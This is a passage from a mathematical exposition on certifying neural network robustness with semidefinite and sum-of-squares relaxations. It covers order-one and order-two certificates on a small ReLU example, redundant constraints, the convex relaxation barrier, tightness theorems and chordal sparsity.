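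$$f - \lambda = \sigma_0 + q_{\mathrm{in}} + q_{\mathrm{mid}},$$

which is an order-one certificate. Control theorists call this way of combining quadratic constraints the S-procedure, and Newton and Papachristodoulou describe it as a special case of the Positivstellensatz, the general name for theorems like those in the table above. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the other direction, by deriving DeepSDP as the dual of a relaxed QCQP.

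The multipliers in DeepSDP also follow the sign rule for certificates, so those for inequalities are nonnegative. If a neuron is active for every allowed input, the constraint $y \ge v$ holds with equality, so Fazlyab and colleagues let its multiplier have either sign.

Both methods work at order one, but they can give different bounds because they start from different constraints. Fazlyab and colleagues include the slope constraints between pairs of neurons and report tighter bounds than those of Raghunathan and colleagues, especially for deep networks.

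### The running example at order one

At order one, the multipliers of all seven constraints in the running example are constants, because multiplying a linear inequality by a nonconstant SOS polynomial would exceed degree two, and the example has no linear equations. The following identity is an order-one certificate for the margin $m = 0.6 - y_1 + 2y_2$:

$$m + 0.15 = \tfrac14(1 + u - 2y_1)^2 + \tfrac14(1 - u^2) - y_1(y_1 - u) + \tfrac12\big(y_2 - u + \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac32 y_2.$$

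To check it, expand the square and add the next two terms:

$$\tfrac14(1 + u - 2y_1)^2 + \tfrac14(1 - u^2) - y_1(y_1 - u) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 u - y_1.$$

Adding $\tfrac12 y_2 - \tfrac12 u + \tfrac14$ and $\tfrac32 y_2$ gives $\tfrac34 - y_1 + 2y_2$, which is $m + 0.15$. On the feasible set the term with $y_1(y_1 - u)$ is zero and every other term is nonnegative, so $m \ge -0.15$.

The bound $-0.15$ comes from the intermediate result $y_1 \le \tfrac12(1 + u)$, which is the upper line of the linear relaxation for the first neuron. This bound improves on the $-0.4$ obtained by bounding each neuron separately, but is still too weak to prove the property.

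A better order-one certificate does not exist. Consider the pseudo-average that puts weight $\tfrac34$ on the point $(u, y_1, y_2) = (1, 1, 0)$ and weight $\tfrac14$ on $(-1, 0, 0)$:

$$L(q) = \tfrac34\, q(1, 1, 0) + \tfrac14\, q(-1, 0, 0).$$

It satisfies $L(1) = 1$ and $L(r^2) \ge 0$, because it is an average over two points. The remaining conditions concern the seven constraints:

| Constraint | Value at $(1,1,0)$ | Value at $(-1,0,0)$ | $L$ |
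|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - u^2 \ge 0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $y_1 \ge 0$ | $1$ | $0$ | $\tfrac34$ |
| $y_1 - u \ge 0$ | $0$ | $1$ | $\tfrac14$ |
| $y_1(y_1 - u) = 0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $y_2 \ge 0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $y_2 - u + \tfrac12 \ge 0$ | $-\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac32$ | $0$ |
| $y_2(y_2 - u + \tfrac12) = 0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

All the conditions hold, and $L(m) = 0.6 - \tfrac34 = -0.15$. Any order-one certificate for a bound $\lambda$ implies $\lambda \le L(m)$, so $\tau_1 = -0.15$.

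The point $(1, 1, 0)$ is infeasible because the second neuron has the value $\tfrac12$ at $u = 1$, but the pseudo-average sets it to 0. The point therefore violates $y_2 - u + \tfrac12 \ge 0$. At order one, however, the inequality only has to hold on average, and the positive value of $y_2 - u + \tfrac12$ at $(-1, 0, 0)$ offsets the violation.

The moment matrix has rank two, so the test for a minimizer fails, but the pseudo-average of the input, $L(u) = \tfrac34 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$, happens to be the true worst input. Running the network on this input gives a margin of 0.1, so it is not a counterexample. If the example used 0.4 instead of 0.6, the property would be false, and the same step would find a violation with a margin of $-0.1$.

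The order-one bound of $-0.15$ depends on writing the input constraint as the quadratic $1 - u^2 \ge 0$. If we replace it with the two inequalities $1 + u \ge 0$ and $1 - u \ge 0$, which describe the same interval, the bound falls to $-\infty$. For any $k \ge 1$, the pseudo-average with weight $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{4k}$ on $(k, k, 0)$ and the remaining weight on $(-k, 0, 0)$ satisfies every order-one condition under these linear constraints, and $L(y_1) = \tfrac{k}{2} + \tfrac14$ grows without limit as $k$ increases.

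With the original seven constraints, the true minimum is 0.1 and the property holds, but it cannot be decided at order one. The verifier can rule out the pseudo-average by moving to order two, where $(1 + u)^2$ may multiply $y_2 - u + \tfrac12$, or by staying at order one and adding a redundant constraint.

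## Tightening a bound that is too weak

Suppose the relaxation gives a bound $\tau_d \le 0$, but neither an attack nor the solution of the moment relaxation has produced a counterexample. The property may still be true, as in the running example, where the order-one bound on $m = 0.6 - y_1 + 2y_2$ is $-0.15$ but the true minimum is 0.1. The verifier can raise the relaxation order, tighten the bounds on the neurons, split the input set, or add redundant constraints.

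### Raising the order, tightening neuron bounds, splitting

Order two is exact for the running example. Write $q = y_1 - u$. Up to multiples of the two ReLU equations,

$$
\begin{aligned}
m - 0.1 = {} & (1+q)^2\, y_2 + (1-q)^2 \big(y_2 - u + \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12 q^2 (1 - u^2) \\
& + q^2 \Big[\big(y_2 - \tfrac12 u - \tfrac34\big)^2 + \tfrac14\big(u + \tfrac12\big)^2 + \tfrac38\Big].
\end{aligned}
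$$

We can check this by substituting $y_1 = 0$ or $y_1 = u$, and $y_2 = 0$ or $y_2 = u - \tfrac12$. In each of the four cases, both sides reduce to the same polynomial in $u$. Every term on the right is nonnegative on the feasible set, so $m \ge 0.1$.

The tighter bound requires a larger SDP. The number of coefficient equations grows from 10 to 35, and the multiplier of each of the five inequalities becomes a 4 by 4 matrix instead of a number. This increase causes no difficulty here, but it does for the large networks considered above.

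Tightening the neuron bounds helps mainly in deeper layers, where interval propagation ignores the dependence between neurons. For example, a second-layer neuron might have pre-activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 1.2$, with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. Interval propagation bounds this between $-1.2$ and $0.8$, which doesn't settle whether the neuron is ever active. A linear program can use the upper bounds $\tfrac12(1 + x)$ and $\tfrac12(1 - x)$ for the two ReLU terms, which add up to 1. The pre-activation is therefore at most $-0.2$, so the neuron is always inactive and the verifier can eliminate it.

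This takes two optimization problems per neuron, one for each end of its interval, and the layers must be processed in order because each uses the bounds from the previous ones. Salman, Yang and colleagues solved these problems as linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 nodes in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total. In the running example, this method cannot tighten the intervals for the two pre-activations because they are already exact.

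Splitting the input set does work there. For $u \le \tfrac12$, the second neuron is inactive and the upper line for the first gives $y_1 \le \tfrac13(1 + u) \le \tfrac12$, so $m \ge 0.1$. For $u \ge \tfrac12$, both neurons are active and $m = u - 0.4 \ge 0.1$. One split is enough because there is only one input. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would produce $2^{784}$ boxes. Verifiers therefore usually split on the state of a neuron, adding $v \ge 0$ in one case and $v \le 0$ in the other, though this can still double the work for each undecided neuron. A case needs no further splitting once its bound is positive, so stronger relaxations reduce the number of cases. For this reason, Yang and colleagues suggest using SDP bounds instead of linear ones in such a search.

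### Redundant constraints

A redundant constraint already holds at every point of the feasible set $S$, so adding it leaves the minimum $\tau$ unchanged. It can still raise $\tau_d$, because it gives the certificate another term and excludes some pseudo-averages. The simplest way to get such a constraint is to multiply two polynomials that are nonnegative on $S$, since their product is also nonnegative there.

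For the running example, multiply an inequality of one neuron by an inequality of the other:

$$y_1\big(y_2 - u + \tfrac12\big) \ge 0, \qquad y_2(y_1 - u) \ge 0.$$

Both products have degree two, so an order-one certificate can use them with constant multipliers. This is enough to reach the true minimum:

$$
\begin{aligned}
m - 0.1 = {} & y_2 + 2\big(\tfrac12 - y_1 + y_2\big)^2 + 2y_1\big(y_2 - u + \tfrac12\big) + 2y_2(y_1 - u) \\
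& - 2y_1(y_1 - u) - 2y_2\big(y_2 - u + \tfrac12\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

Expanding the right side cancels every quadratic term and leaves $\tfrac12 - y_1 + 2y_2$, which is $m - 0.1$. On $S$ the last two terms are zero and the others are nonnegative, so the certificate proves the property at order one. It never uses $1 - u^2 \ge 0$, so it proves $m \ge 0.1$ for every real input $u$.

The pseudo-average that gave the bound $-0.15$ had weight $\tfrac34$ on $(u, y_1, y_2) = (1, 1, 0)$ and weight $\tfrac14$ on $(-1, 0, 0)$. The product $y_1(y_2 - u + \tfrac12)$ equals $-\tfrac12$ at $(1, 1, 0)$ and 0 at $(-1, 0, 0)$, so its pseudo-average is $-\tfrac38$, which violates the new constraint.

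That product alone does not improve the bound, however. Any pseudo-average $L$ with $L(m) = -0.15$ must make every term of the earlier certificate for $m + 0.15$ zero. This fixes

$$L(u) = \tfrac12, \quad L(y_1) = \tfrac34, \quad L(y_2) = 0, \quad L(u^2) = 1, \quad L(uy_1) = L(y_1^2) = \tfrac34,$$

and leaves one free number, $t = L(y_2^2)$, which can lie anywhere from 0 to $\tfrac34$. The remaining values are $L(uy_2) = t$ and $L(y_1y_2) = \tfrac12 t$, so

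$$L\big(y_1(y_2 - u + \tfrac12)\big) = \tfrac12 t - \tfrac38, \qquad L\big(y_2(y_1 - u)\big) = -\tfrac12 t.$$

The constraint on $y_1(y_2 - u + \tfrac12)$ requires $t = \tfrac34$, and the constraint on $y_2(y_1 - u)$ requires $t = 0$. Either constraint alone still allows a pseudo-average with the value $-0.15$, but no pseudo-average with that value satisfies both.

The helpful products are not known in advance, but a verifier can search for them by solving the relaxation, evaluating a list of candidate products at the resulting pseudo-average, adding those that are negative, and solving again. If the solver returns a value of $t$ strictly between 0 and $\tfrac34$, this procedure finds both products in one round.

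Each neuron has two linear inequalities, $y \ge 0$ and $y - v \ge 0$, so each pair of neurons gives four candidate products, or 1,998,000 in total for 1,000 undecided neurons. Adding these products doesn't change the size of the Gram matrix, but it links neurons that no original constraint connects, which makes the matrix harder to divide into smaller ones.

A cheaper choice is to multiply a neuron's inequalities by the bounds on its own pre-activation, which gives four products per neuron, or 4,000 in total. In the running example the second neuron has the pre-activation $u - \tfrac12$, whose bounds are equivalent to $1 + u \ge 0$ and $1 - u \ge 0$. Two of its products give another exact certificate:

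$$
\begin{aligned}
m - 0.1 = {} & \tfrac12\big(u - 2y_1 + \tfrac12\big)^2 - 2y_1(y_1 - u) + \tfrac12(1 + u)\big(y_2 - u + \tfrac12\big) \\
& + \tfrac12(1 - u)\,y_2 + \tfrac14\big(y_2 - u + \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac34 y_2.
\end{aligned}
$$

No term contains both $y_1$ and $y_2$. The two neurons are connected only through $u^2$, since the square that bounds the first neuron contributes $\tfrac12 u^2$ and the products for the second contribute $-\tfrac12 u^2$.

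### The barrier for neuron-by-neuron relaxations

Most fast verifiers use linear relaxations instead of SDPs. If a pre-activation $v$ ranges over $[l, w]$ with $l < 0 < w$, the tightest convex region around the ReLU graph is the triangle

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge v, \qquad y \le \frac{w(v - l)}{w - l}.$$

In the running example, the sloping upper edges are $y_1 \le \tfrac12(1 + u)$ and $y_2 \le \tfrac14(1 + u)$. The linear program (LP) with both triangles has its minimum at $u = \tfrac12$, $y_1 = \tfrac34$, $y_2 = 0$, where the margin is $-0.15$, the same as the plain order-one bound.

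No other convex relaxation that treats the two neurons separately can do better. The point $(u, y_1) = (\tfrac12, \tfrac34)$ lies on the line segment between $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, two points on the first neuron's graph, and $(u, y_2) = (\tfrac12, 0)$ is on the second neuron's graph. Any convex regions containing the two graphs therefore still allow the point with margin $-0.15$.

Salman and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. They consider relaxations that replace each activation $x = \sigma(z)$ with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on $x$. The tightest of these uses the convex hull of the graph of $\sigma$, which for ReLU is the triangle. They showed that the Lagrangian dual of the original nonconvex problem, which attaches a constant multiplier to each equation $x = \sigma(z)$, gives exactly the same bound as this relaxation for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several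 other activations. They call this shared bound a convex relaxation barrier.

Their experiments measured how much the barrier matters in practice. The robust error of a classifier is the share of test images that it misclassifies for at least one allowed perturbation. Every image that a verifier fails to certify counts towards its upper bound on this error. The table gives results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on handwritten digits:

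| Training | Radius | Robust error according to MILP | Upper bound, best triangle LP | Upper bound, faster LP method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Against an LP relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

The mixed-integer solver had an hour per problem, which was not always enough for the first two networks. The best triangle LP still leaves a large gap for them, despite using the tightest neuron bounds that the method can compute. The gap is small for the third network because training favoured weights for which the relaxation works well. The barrier is therefore most serious for someone who has to verify a network they cannot retrain.

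One way past the barrier is to relax each neuron separately but take its individual inputs into account. The triangle uses only their weighted sum, the pre-activation. Consider $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with both inputs in $[0, 1]$. At $x = (1, 0)$ the neuron's value is 0, but the triangle allows $y = \tfrac12$. The inequality $y \le x_2$ holds for all inputs and excludes this value. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a stronger single-neuron relaxation and reports that a fast propagation method based on it outperforms the best possible triangle relaxation. The stronger relaxation cannot help in the running example because each neuron there has only one input.

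Semidefinite relaxations are also outside the framework of Salman and colleagues, because the positive semidefinite matrix constrains products of variables from different neurons. But being outside the framework does not guarantee a better bound, as the value $-0.15$ shows.

### Making order one at least as strong as the linear program

For binary networks, Yang and colleagues proved that the plain order-one bound can even be worse than the LP bound. Consider a neuron $y = \operatorname{sign}(v)$ with $v = w^\top x + b$, where the entries of $x$ are $\pm1$, $N$ of the weights are $\pm1$ and the rest are zero. Assume $|b| < N$, so that the neuron is undecided if $x$ can be any sign vector. The linear relaxation requires $-1 \le y \le 1$ and

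$$y \ge \frac{2v}{N + b} - 1, \qquad y \le \frac{2v}{N - b} + 1.$$

Their theorem states that every binary network with at least two hidden layers has an affine objective for which the LP bound is strictly higher than the order-one bound. The proof uses the objective $f = y + 1 - 2v/(N + b)$ for a neuron in the last hidden layer. The LP contains the constraint $f \ge 0$, so its bound is at least 0.

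To see what the order-one relaxation allows, suppose all the weights are nonzero and fix the previous layer at $x = w$. Then $v = N + b$, which is positive, so the network gives $y = 1$. Let the pseudo-average put half its weight on $y = 1$ and half on $y = -1$. Then $y^2 = 1$ holds, and $yv \ge 0$ holds on average because the average of $yv$ is 0. But the average of $f$ is $0 + 1 - 2 = -1$. The construction requires that the earlier layers can produce $x = w$, at least within the relaxation, but the proof gives the moments only for the last two layers and does not show this.

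Order two removes the disadvantage, since every inequality of the LP has an order-two certificate. To achieve the same at order one, Yang and colleagues use their second encoding of the sign function, with $(y + 1)v \ge 0$ and $(y - 1)v \ge 0$, and add two families of redundant constraints:

$$(y + 1)(N - w^\top x) \ge 0, \qquad (1 - y)(N + w^\top x) \ge 0.$$

Both hold because $y$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, and $w^\top x$ between $-N$ and $N$. In the first layer, this requires rescaling the inputs to $[-1, 1]$. With these constraints, the order-one bound is never worse than the LP bound for an affine objective. It is also never worse than the original order-one bound, and is strictly better for some objectives if there are at least two hidden layers.

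The proof is short. Adding two of the constraints gives

$$(y - 1)v + (y + 1)(N - w^\top x) = (N + b)(y + 1) - 2v,$$

and dividing by $N + b$ yields the lower linear inequality. The other two constraints yield the upper one in the same way. Everything the LP can prove therefore has an order-one certificate.

The redundant constraints are essential. With only the second encoding, a different pseudo-average still gives $f$ a negative value ($1 - \sqrt2 \approx -0.41$ for $b = 0$). On a randomly generated network with 500 inputs and layers of 100 neurons, adding the redundant constraints raised the bound from about $-78$ to $-16$. The LP bound was $-77$.

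The same idea works for ReLU, where the plain order-one relaxation of a single neuron can also be weaker than the triangle. Suppose $v$ lies in $[-p, w]$ with $p, w > 0$, and add the products $y(w - v) \ge 0$ and $(y - v)(v + p) \ge 0$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
w(v + p) - (w + p)y = {} & \frac{p}{w}\, y(w - v) + \frac{w}{p}\,(y - v)(v + p) \\
& + \frac{1}{pw}\big(w(v + p) - (w + p)y\big)^2 - \frac{(w + p)^2}{pw}\, y(y - v).
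\end{aligned}
$$

The left side is nonnegative exactly when $y$ is on or below the sloping edge of the triangle, and the right side is an order-one certificate of that nonnegativity. So two products per undecided neuron ensure that the SDP bound is at least as good as the triangle LP bound with the same intervals.

### When a relaxation is provably tight

*On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) restates the order-one rank test for tightness in terms of the vectors that represent the number 1 and the variables. The moment matrix has rank one exactly when all the vectors are parallel to $\vec e$, the unit vector for the number 1, so that each vector's component along $\vec e$ equals its length in absolute value. In the running example at order one, the vector for $u$ has length 1 but its component along $\vec e$ is only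 $\tfrac12$, so the matrix does not have rank one. The paper uses this criterion to derive a condition under which the relaxation is exact for a network with one hidden layer.

Zhang's argument does not carry over directly to DeepSDP, which also includes constraints for the input set and the safety property. In *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, Azuma, Kim and Yamashita derived tightness conditions for DeepSDP in three cases:

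- a network with a single neuron;
- a network with one hidden layer and an ellipsoidal input set;
- a network with one hidden layer, a box as its input set and a diagonal weight matrix.

With a diagonal weight matrix, each neuron has an input of its own, so the third case splits into separate single-neuron problems.

Even a single neuron can cause a gap if the objective also contains its input. For $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ with $u$ in $[-1, 3]$, the maximum of $y - \tfrac34 u$ is 0.75, but order one with the quadratic box constraint gives only 0.875. Such objectives arise naturally, because eliminating a neuron that is always active puts its pre-activation into the objective. Order two closes the gap. Up to a multiple of $y(y - u)$,

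$$3(u + 1) - 4y = (1 + u - y)^2(3 - u) + 2(u + 1)^2(y - u) + 3(y - u)^2(u + 1),$$

which proves $y - \tfrac34 u \le 0.75$.

The order-two theorem of July 2026 by Azuma and colleagues allows some interaction between neurons. Their small example has four inputs in $[-1, 1]$ and four neurons with the pre-activations

$$v_1 = \tfrac12 u_1 + u_2, \qquad v_2 = -\tfrac12 u_1 + u_3, \qquad v_3 = u_4, \qquad v_4 = u_2 + 2.$$

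The fourth neuron is always active, so the verifier eliminates it. The other three meet the earlier conditions on shared inputs. The first two share only $u_1$, and the third shares nothing. In $v_1$ and $v_2$, the shared part ranges over $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$ and the private part over $[-1, 1]$, so for any value of $u_1$ the private inputs can make each pre-activation positive or negative.

The theorem also requires a neuron that shares no inputs to meet one of the single-neuron conditions above. The objective for a pair may depend on the inputs only through the weighted sum of shared inputs and the weighted sums of private inputs in the two pre-activations. The term $u_2$ left over from the fourth neuron is allowed because it is the private part of $v_1$.

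The proof reduces a pair of neurons to the cases $t = -1$ and $t = 1$, where $t$ is their shared sum, rescaled to $[-1, 1]$. With $t$ fixed, the neurons vary independently, and the convex hull of each one's graph is a triangle. Azuma and colleagues show that the convex hull for the whole pair consists of all convex combinations of points from these two cases. Every valid linear inequality for the pair is therefore a sum of valid inequalities for the individual neurons, and each single-neuron inequality has an order-two certificate.

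The theorem guarantees that the order-two SDP is tight, but it does not identify networks that need one. If single-neuron inequalities in $t$, $v$ and $y$ describe the pair exactly, a linear program that contains them is also exact, and Azuma and colleagues reduce the pair's problem to a linear program.

Ordinary trained networks are far from meeting these conditions. In a fully connected layer without zero weights, any two neurons share all their inputs. Fixing those inputs fixes the sign of both neurons, so the condition on private inputs fails whenever two neurons are undecided. In a convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a neuron away from the border shares inputs with 24 others in its own channel, and with more in every other channel. If that neuron is undecided, the theorem allows at most one of these neighbours to be undecided too. The theorem also covers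 only one hidden layer, and the paper tests it only on the four-neuron example. The paper leaves open the case in which an undecided neuron shares inputs with two or more other undecided neurons.

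## Splitting the problem along the layers of the network

Higher orders and extra constraints help only if the resulting SDP is small enough to solve. For the binary networks of Yang and colleagues, with layers of 784, 500, 500 and 10, the order-two Gram matrix has about 1.6 million rows and would take about 10 terabytes to store. The order-one Gram matrix fits in 13 megabytes, but the SDP is still difficult to solve because a standard solver also builds a matrix with one row for each of the roughly 1.6 million coefficient equations.

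Many of the products in these matrices do not appear in the problem. For example, no constraint contains both a pixel and a neuron of the second hidden layer, because that neuron depends on the pixels only through the first hidden layer. Each constraint involves only a limited group of variables, a property called correlative sparsity. The verifier can therefore replace the large matrix with smaller ones, one per group.

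### The graph of variables

The groups can be found from a graph with one vertex per variable. Two variables share an edge if they appear in the same constraint or if their product appears in the objective. A margin objective is linear, so it adds no edges.

Newton and Papachristodoulou work through a network with one input $x_0$ in $[-1, 1]$, three layers of one ReLU neuron each, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and one output $x_4$. The constraints of each neuron contain only that neuron and the one before it, so the graph is a line:

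$$x_0 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3 - x_4.$$

A clique is a set of vertices in which every two are joined. It is maximal if no further vertex can be added. Here the maximal cliques are

$$\{x_0, x_1\}, \quad \{x_1, x_2\}, \quad \{x_2, x_3\}, \quad \{x_3, x_4\}.$$

Each clique has its own Gram matrix, whose rows correspond to monomials in the clique's two variables. At order one, four matrices with 3 rows each replace a single matrix with 6 rows. At order two, four matrices with 6 rows each replace one with 21. Substituting the affine output would remove the last clique. The saving grows with depth. At order two, a network of a hundred one-neuron layers needs either a single matrix with 5,253 rows or a hundred small ones that still have 6 rows each.

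### Splitting a positive semidefinite matrix

The split relies on a 1988 theorem by Agler, Helton, McCullough and Rodman about chordal graphs. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, which is an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. If a positive semidefinite matrix has a zero wherever a chordal graph has no edge, the matrix is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that each have nonzero entries only within one maximal clique of the graph.

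For the line $s - t - w$, for example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In terms of polynomials, this is $s^2 + 2st + 2t^2 + 2tw + w^2 = (s + t)^2 + (t + w)^2$.

Without chords the split can fail. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac32 & 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 1 & \tfrac32 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & \tfrac32 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 & \tfrac32 \end{pmatrix}$$

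has the pattern of a cycle of four vertices, and its eigenvalues $\tfrac32 \pm \sqrt2$ are positive. Its maximal cliques are the four edges. A positive semidefinite matrix for one edge has $1$ or $-1$ off the diagonal, so its two diagonal entries have a product of at least 1 and therefore a sum of at least 2. Four edges would need a total of 8 on the diagonal, but the matrix has only 6.

Adding edges until the graph is chordal solves this problem, and the resulting graph is called a chordal extension. For the square, one diagonal is enough, and the maximal cliques are then two triangles.

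### Two ways to group the neurons

Newton and Papachristodoulou group each pair of adjacent layers, because every neuron shares a constraint with the whole previous layer. A network with $\ell$ hidden layers has $\ell + 1$ groups if the outputs count as variables. The binary network above has two groups once we eliminate the outputs by substitution. One contains the 784 inputs and the first hidden layer, and the other contains both hidden layers.

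Yang and colleagues use smaller groups, which are valid only at order one. At that order the multipliers of the quadratic constraints are constants, so the only products that matter are those already in the constraints. A first-layer constraint contains products of the neuron with each input but no products of two inputs, so the inputs need no edges between them. This also holds if the input set is a Euclidean ball, because its constraint contains only squares.

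Two neurons that both depend on the same two inputs then form a cycle of four vertices. More generally, if two fully connected layers each contain a pair of unjoined vertices, those four vertices form a cycle without a chord. Every chordal extension must therefore join all the vertices in at least one of the two layers to one another. Yang and colleagues choose the first hidden layer, and each group consists of that layer and a single neuron or input outside it. With two hidden layers, there are $n_0 + n_2$ groups of $n_1 + 1$ variables, or $784 + 500 = 1{,}284$ groups of 501 here.

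| Grouping | Groups | Variables in the largest | Rows at order one | Equations at order one | Rows at order two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,784 | 1,785 | 1,594,005 | 1,594,005 |
| Consecutive layers | 2 | 1,284 | 1,285 | 1,202,005 | 826,255 |
| First hidden layer plus one | 1,284 | 501 | 502 | 770,319 | not valid |

The row counts are for the largest Gram matrix. The number of equations falls much less than the size of the matrices because the network contains 642,000 products of neighbouring neurons. Yang and colleagues estimate the number of equations as $O(p\rho^{2d})$ for $p$ groups of at most $\rho$ variables, compared with $O(n^{2d})$ without groups. For this network and $d = 1$, the estimate with groups is about a hundred times larger than the estimate without groups, because it counts a product again for every group that contains it. The 1,284 Gram matrices have about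 162 million distinct entries in total, compared with 1.6 million for the single matrix. So if all weights were nonzero and all neurons undecided, this grouping alone would not make the problem easy.

In practice, zero weights and decided neurons shrink the groups. A zero weight removes an edge, and about a third of the weights in one of the trained networks are zero. A decided sign neuron is a constant, so it is no longer a variable. If only 60 neurons of the first hidden layer are undecided, the groups have at most 61 variables. The largest trained network of Yang and colleagues has 3,072 inputs and hidden layers of 5,000 and 800 neurons. If it were fully connected and all its neurons were undecided, it would have 3,872 groups of 5,001 variables. Yang and colleagues solved its relaxation within an hour for 21 of 22 images, so the actual groups must have been far smaller.

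A ReLU neuron that is always active is less convenient, because its pre-activation depends on the whole previous layer. Substituting the pre-activation into the next layer links variables two layers apart and adds edges to the graph, so keeping the neuron's variable and its linear equation can be better.

For a network with a single hidden layer, another way to split the problem is to group undecided neurons that share inputs, as Azuma and colleagues do. This depends on sparse weights, since in a fully connected layer all the undecided neurons would end up in one group.

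### The running example in two groups

In the running example, the constraints of the first neuron contain $u$ and $y_1$, and those of the second contain $u$ and $y_2$. The groups are $\{u, y_1\}$ and $\{u, y_2\}$, with $u$ as the shared variable. The order-one certificate that used the bounds on each neuron's own pre-activation contains no product of $y_1$ and $y_2$, so it splits into two parts:

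$$
\begin{aligned}
\tfrac12\big(u + \tfrac12\big)^2 - y_1 &= \tfrac12\big(u - 2y_1 + \tfrac12\big)^2 - 2y_1(y_1 - u), \\
\tfrac12 + 2y_2 - \tfrac12\big(u + \tfrac12\big)^2 &= \tfrac12(1 + u)\big(y_2 - u + \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac12(1 - u)\,y_2 \\
&\quad + \tfrac14\big(y_2 - u + \tfrac12\big) + \tfrac34 y_2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line proves $y_1 \le \tfrac12(u + \tfrac12)^2$ and the second proves $\tfrac12 + 2y_2 \ge \tfrac12(u + \tfrac12)^2$. Adding them cancels the polynomial in $u$ and gives $m - 0.1 \ge 0$. Sparse certificates in general have this form. Each group proves its own inequality, and the groups are linked only by polynomials in their shared variables.

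Adding the redundant constraint $y_1(y_2 - u + \tfrac12) \ge 0$ would undo the split, because it joins $y_1$ to $y_2$ and leaves a single group of three variables. Constraints that each involve one neuron and the previous layer tighten the bound and preserve the split.

With only the original seven constraints, the split also works at order two. The first line is unchanged. For the second, write $w = y_2 - u + \tfrac12$. Up to a multiple of the ReLU equation $y_2 w = 0$,

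$$
\begin{aligned}
\tfrac12 + 2y_2 - \tfrac12\big(u + \tfrac12\big)^2 = {} & \big(\tfrac12 u^2 + \tfrac34 u + \tfrac12\big) w + \big(\tfrac12 u^2 - \tfrac54 u + \tfrac32\big) y_2 \\
& + \tfrac14 (w^2 + y_2^2)(1 - u^2) + \tfrac14 w^2 (1 + u)^2 + \tfrac14 y_2^2 (1 - u)^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

Setting $y_2 = 0$ and then $w = 0$ confirms the identity. Neither quadratic multiplier has a real root, so both are positive and hence SOS. The sparse bound at order two is therefore 0.1, which is the true minimum. It uses two Gram matrices with 6 rows each instead of one with 10 rows.

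### What sparsity costs in accuracy

At order one, the sparse bound equals the dense one, provided that the groups of variables are the maximal cliques of a chordal graph. Each product of two variables occurs in exactly one place in the upper half of the order-one Gram matrix, so the coefficients of the certificate fix every entry. If two variables are not multiplied together in the objective or any constraint, their entry is zero. The matrix of every order-one certificate therefore has the required pattern of zeros, so the theorem lets us split it among the groups. The row for the constant 1 belongs to every group, which does not affect chordality.

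At higher orders, several pairs of monomials can have the same product, so the coefficients no longer determine the entries. A dense certificate can then use monomials that mix variables from different groups, as long as these terms cancel. Sparse certificates exclude these monomials, so their bounds may be lower at the same order.

The sparse bounds still converge to $\tau$ as the order grows if two conditions hold. First, each group needs a constraint that places its variables in a ball, which the verifier can derive from bounds on the inputs and neurons. Second, the groups must have the running intersection property, which means they can be ordered $I_1, \dots, I_p$ so that the variables each $I_k$ shares with the earlier groups all belong to a single earlier group. In the chain of single neurons, $\{x_2, x_3\}$ shares only $x_2$ with the earlier groups, and $\{x_1, x_2\}$ contains it.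 The maximal cliques of a chordal graph always have such an order.

A small problem shows what can happen otherwise. Let $s$, $t$, $w$ and $z$ each be $1$ or $-1$, and minimize

$$sz - st - tw - wz$$

with the groups $\{s,t\}$, $\{t,w\}$, $\{w,z\}$ and $\{z,s\}$. The true minimum is $-2$. A value of $-4$ would require $s = t = w = z$ and also $s = -z$. But each pair can satisfy its own requirement, with half the weight on each of its two possible assignments. Every single variable then has the average 0, so the groups agree on the variables they share. The sparse bound is $-4$ at every order, however large.

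Yang and colleagues mention such a grouping, which pairs each neuron separately with every neuron in the adjacent layers. They found that it is generally faster but gives much coarser bounds. They also state that the pairs have the running intersection property when listed in layer order, but this cannot be right for fully connected layers with two or more neurons each. Two neurons with the same two inputs give four pairs that form a cycle. In any ordering of these pairs, the last one shares both its variables with earlier pairs, but no earlier pair contains both.

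The groups of 501 variables fail at order two for another reason. The multipliers are then polynomials, and multiplying a constraint by them creates products between all its variables. All the variables of a constraint must therefore be in one group, but a first-layer constraint contains all 784 inputs. A relaxation for Lipschitz constants avoids this problem by using order two only for small groups and order one for constraints with many variables.

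### Term sparsity

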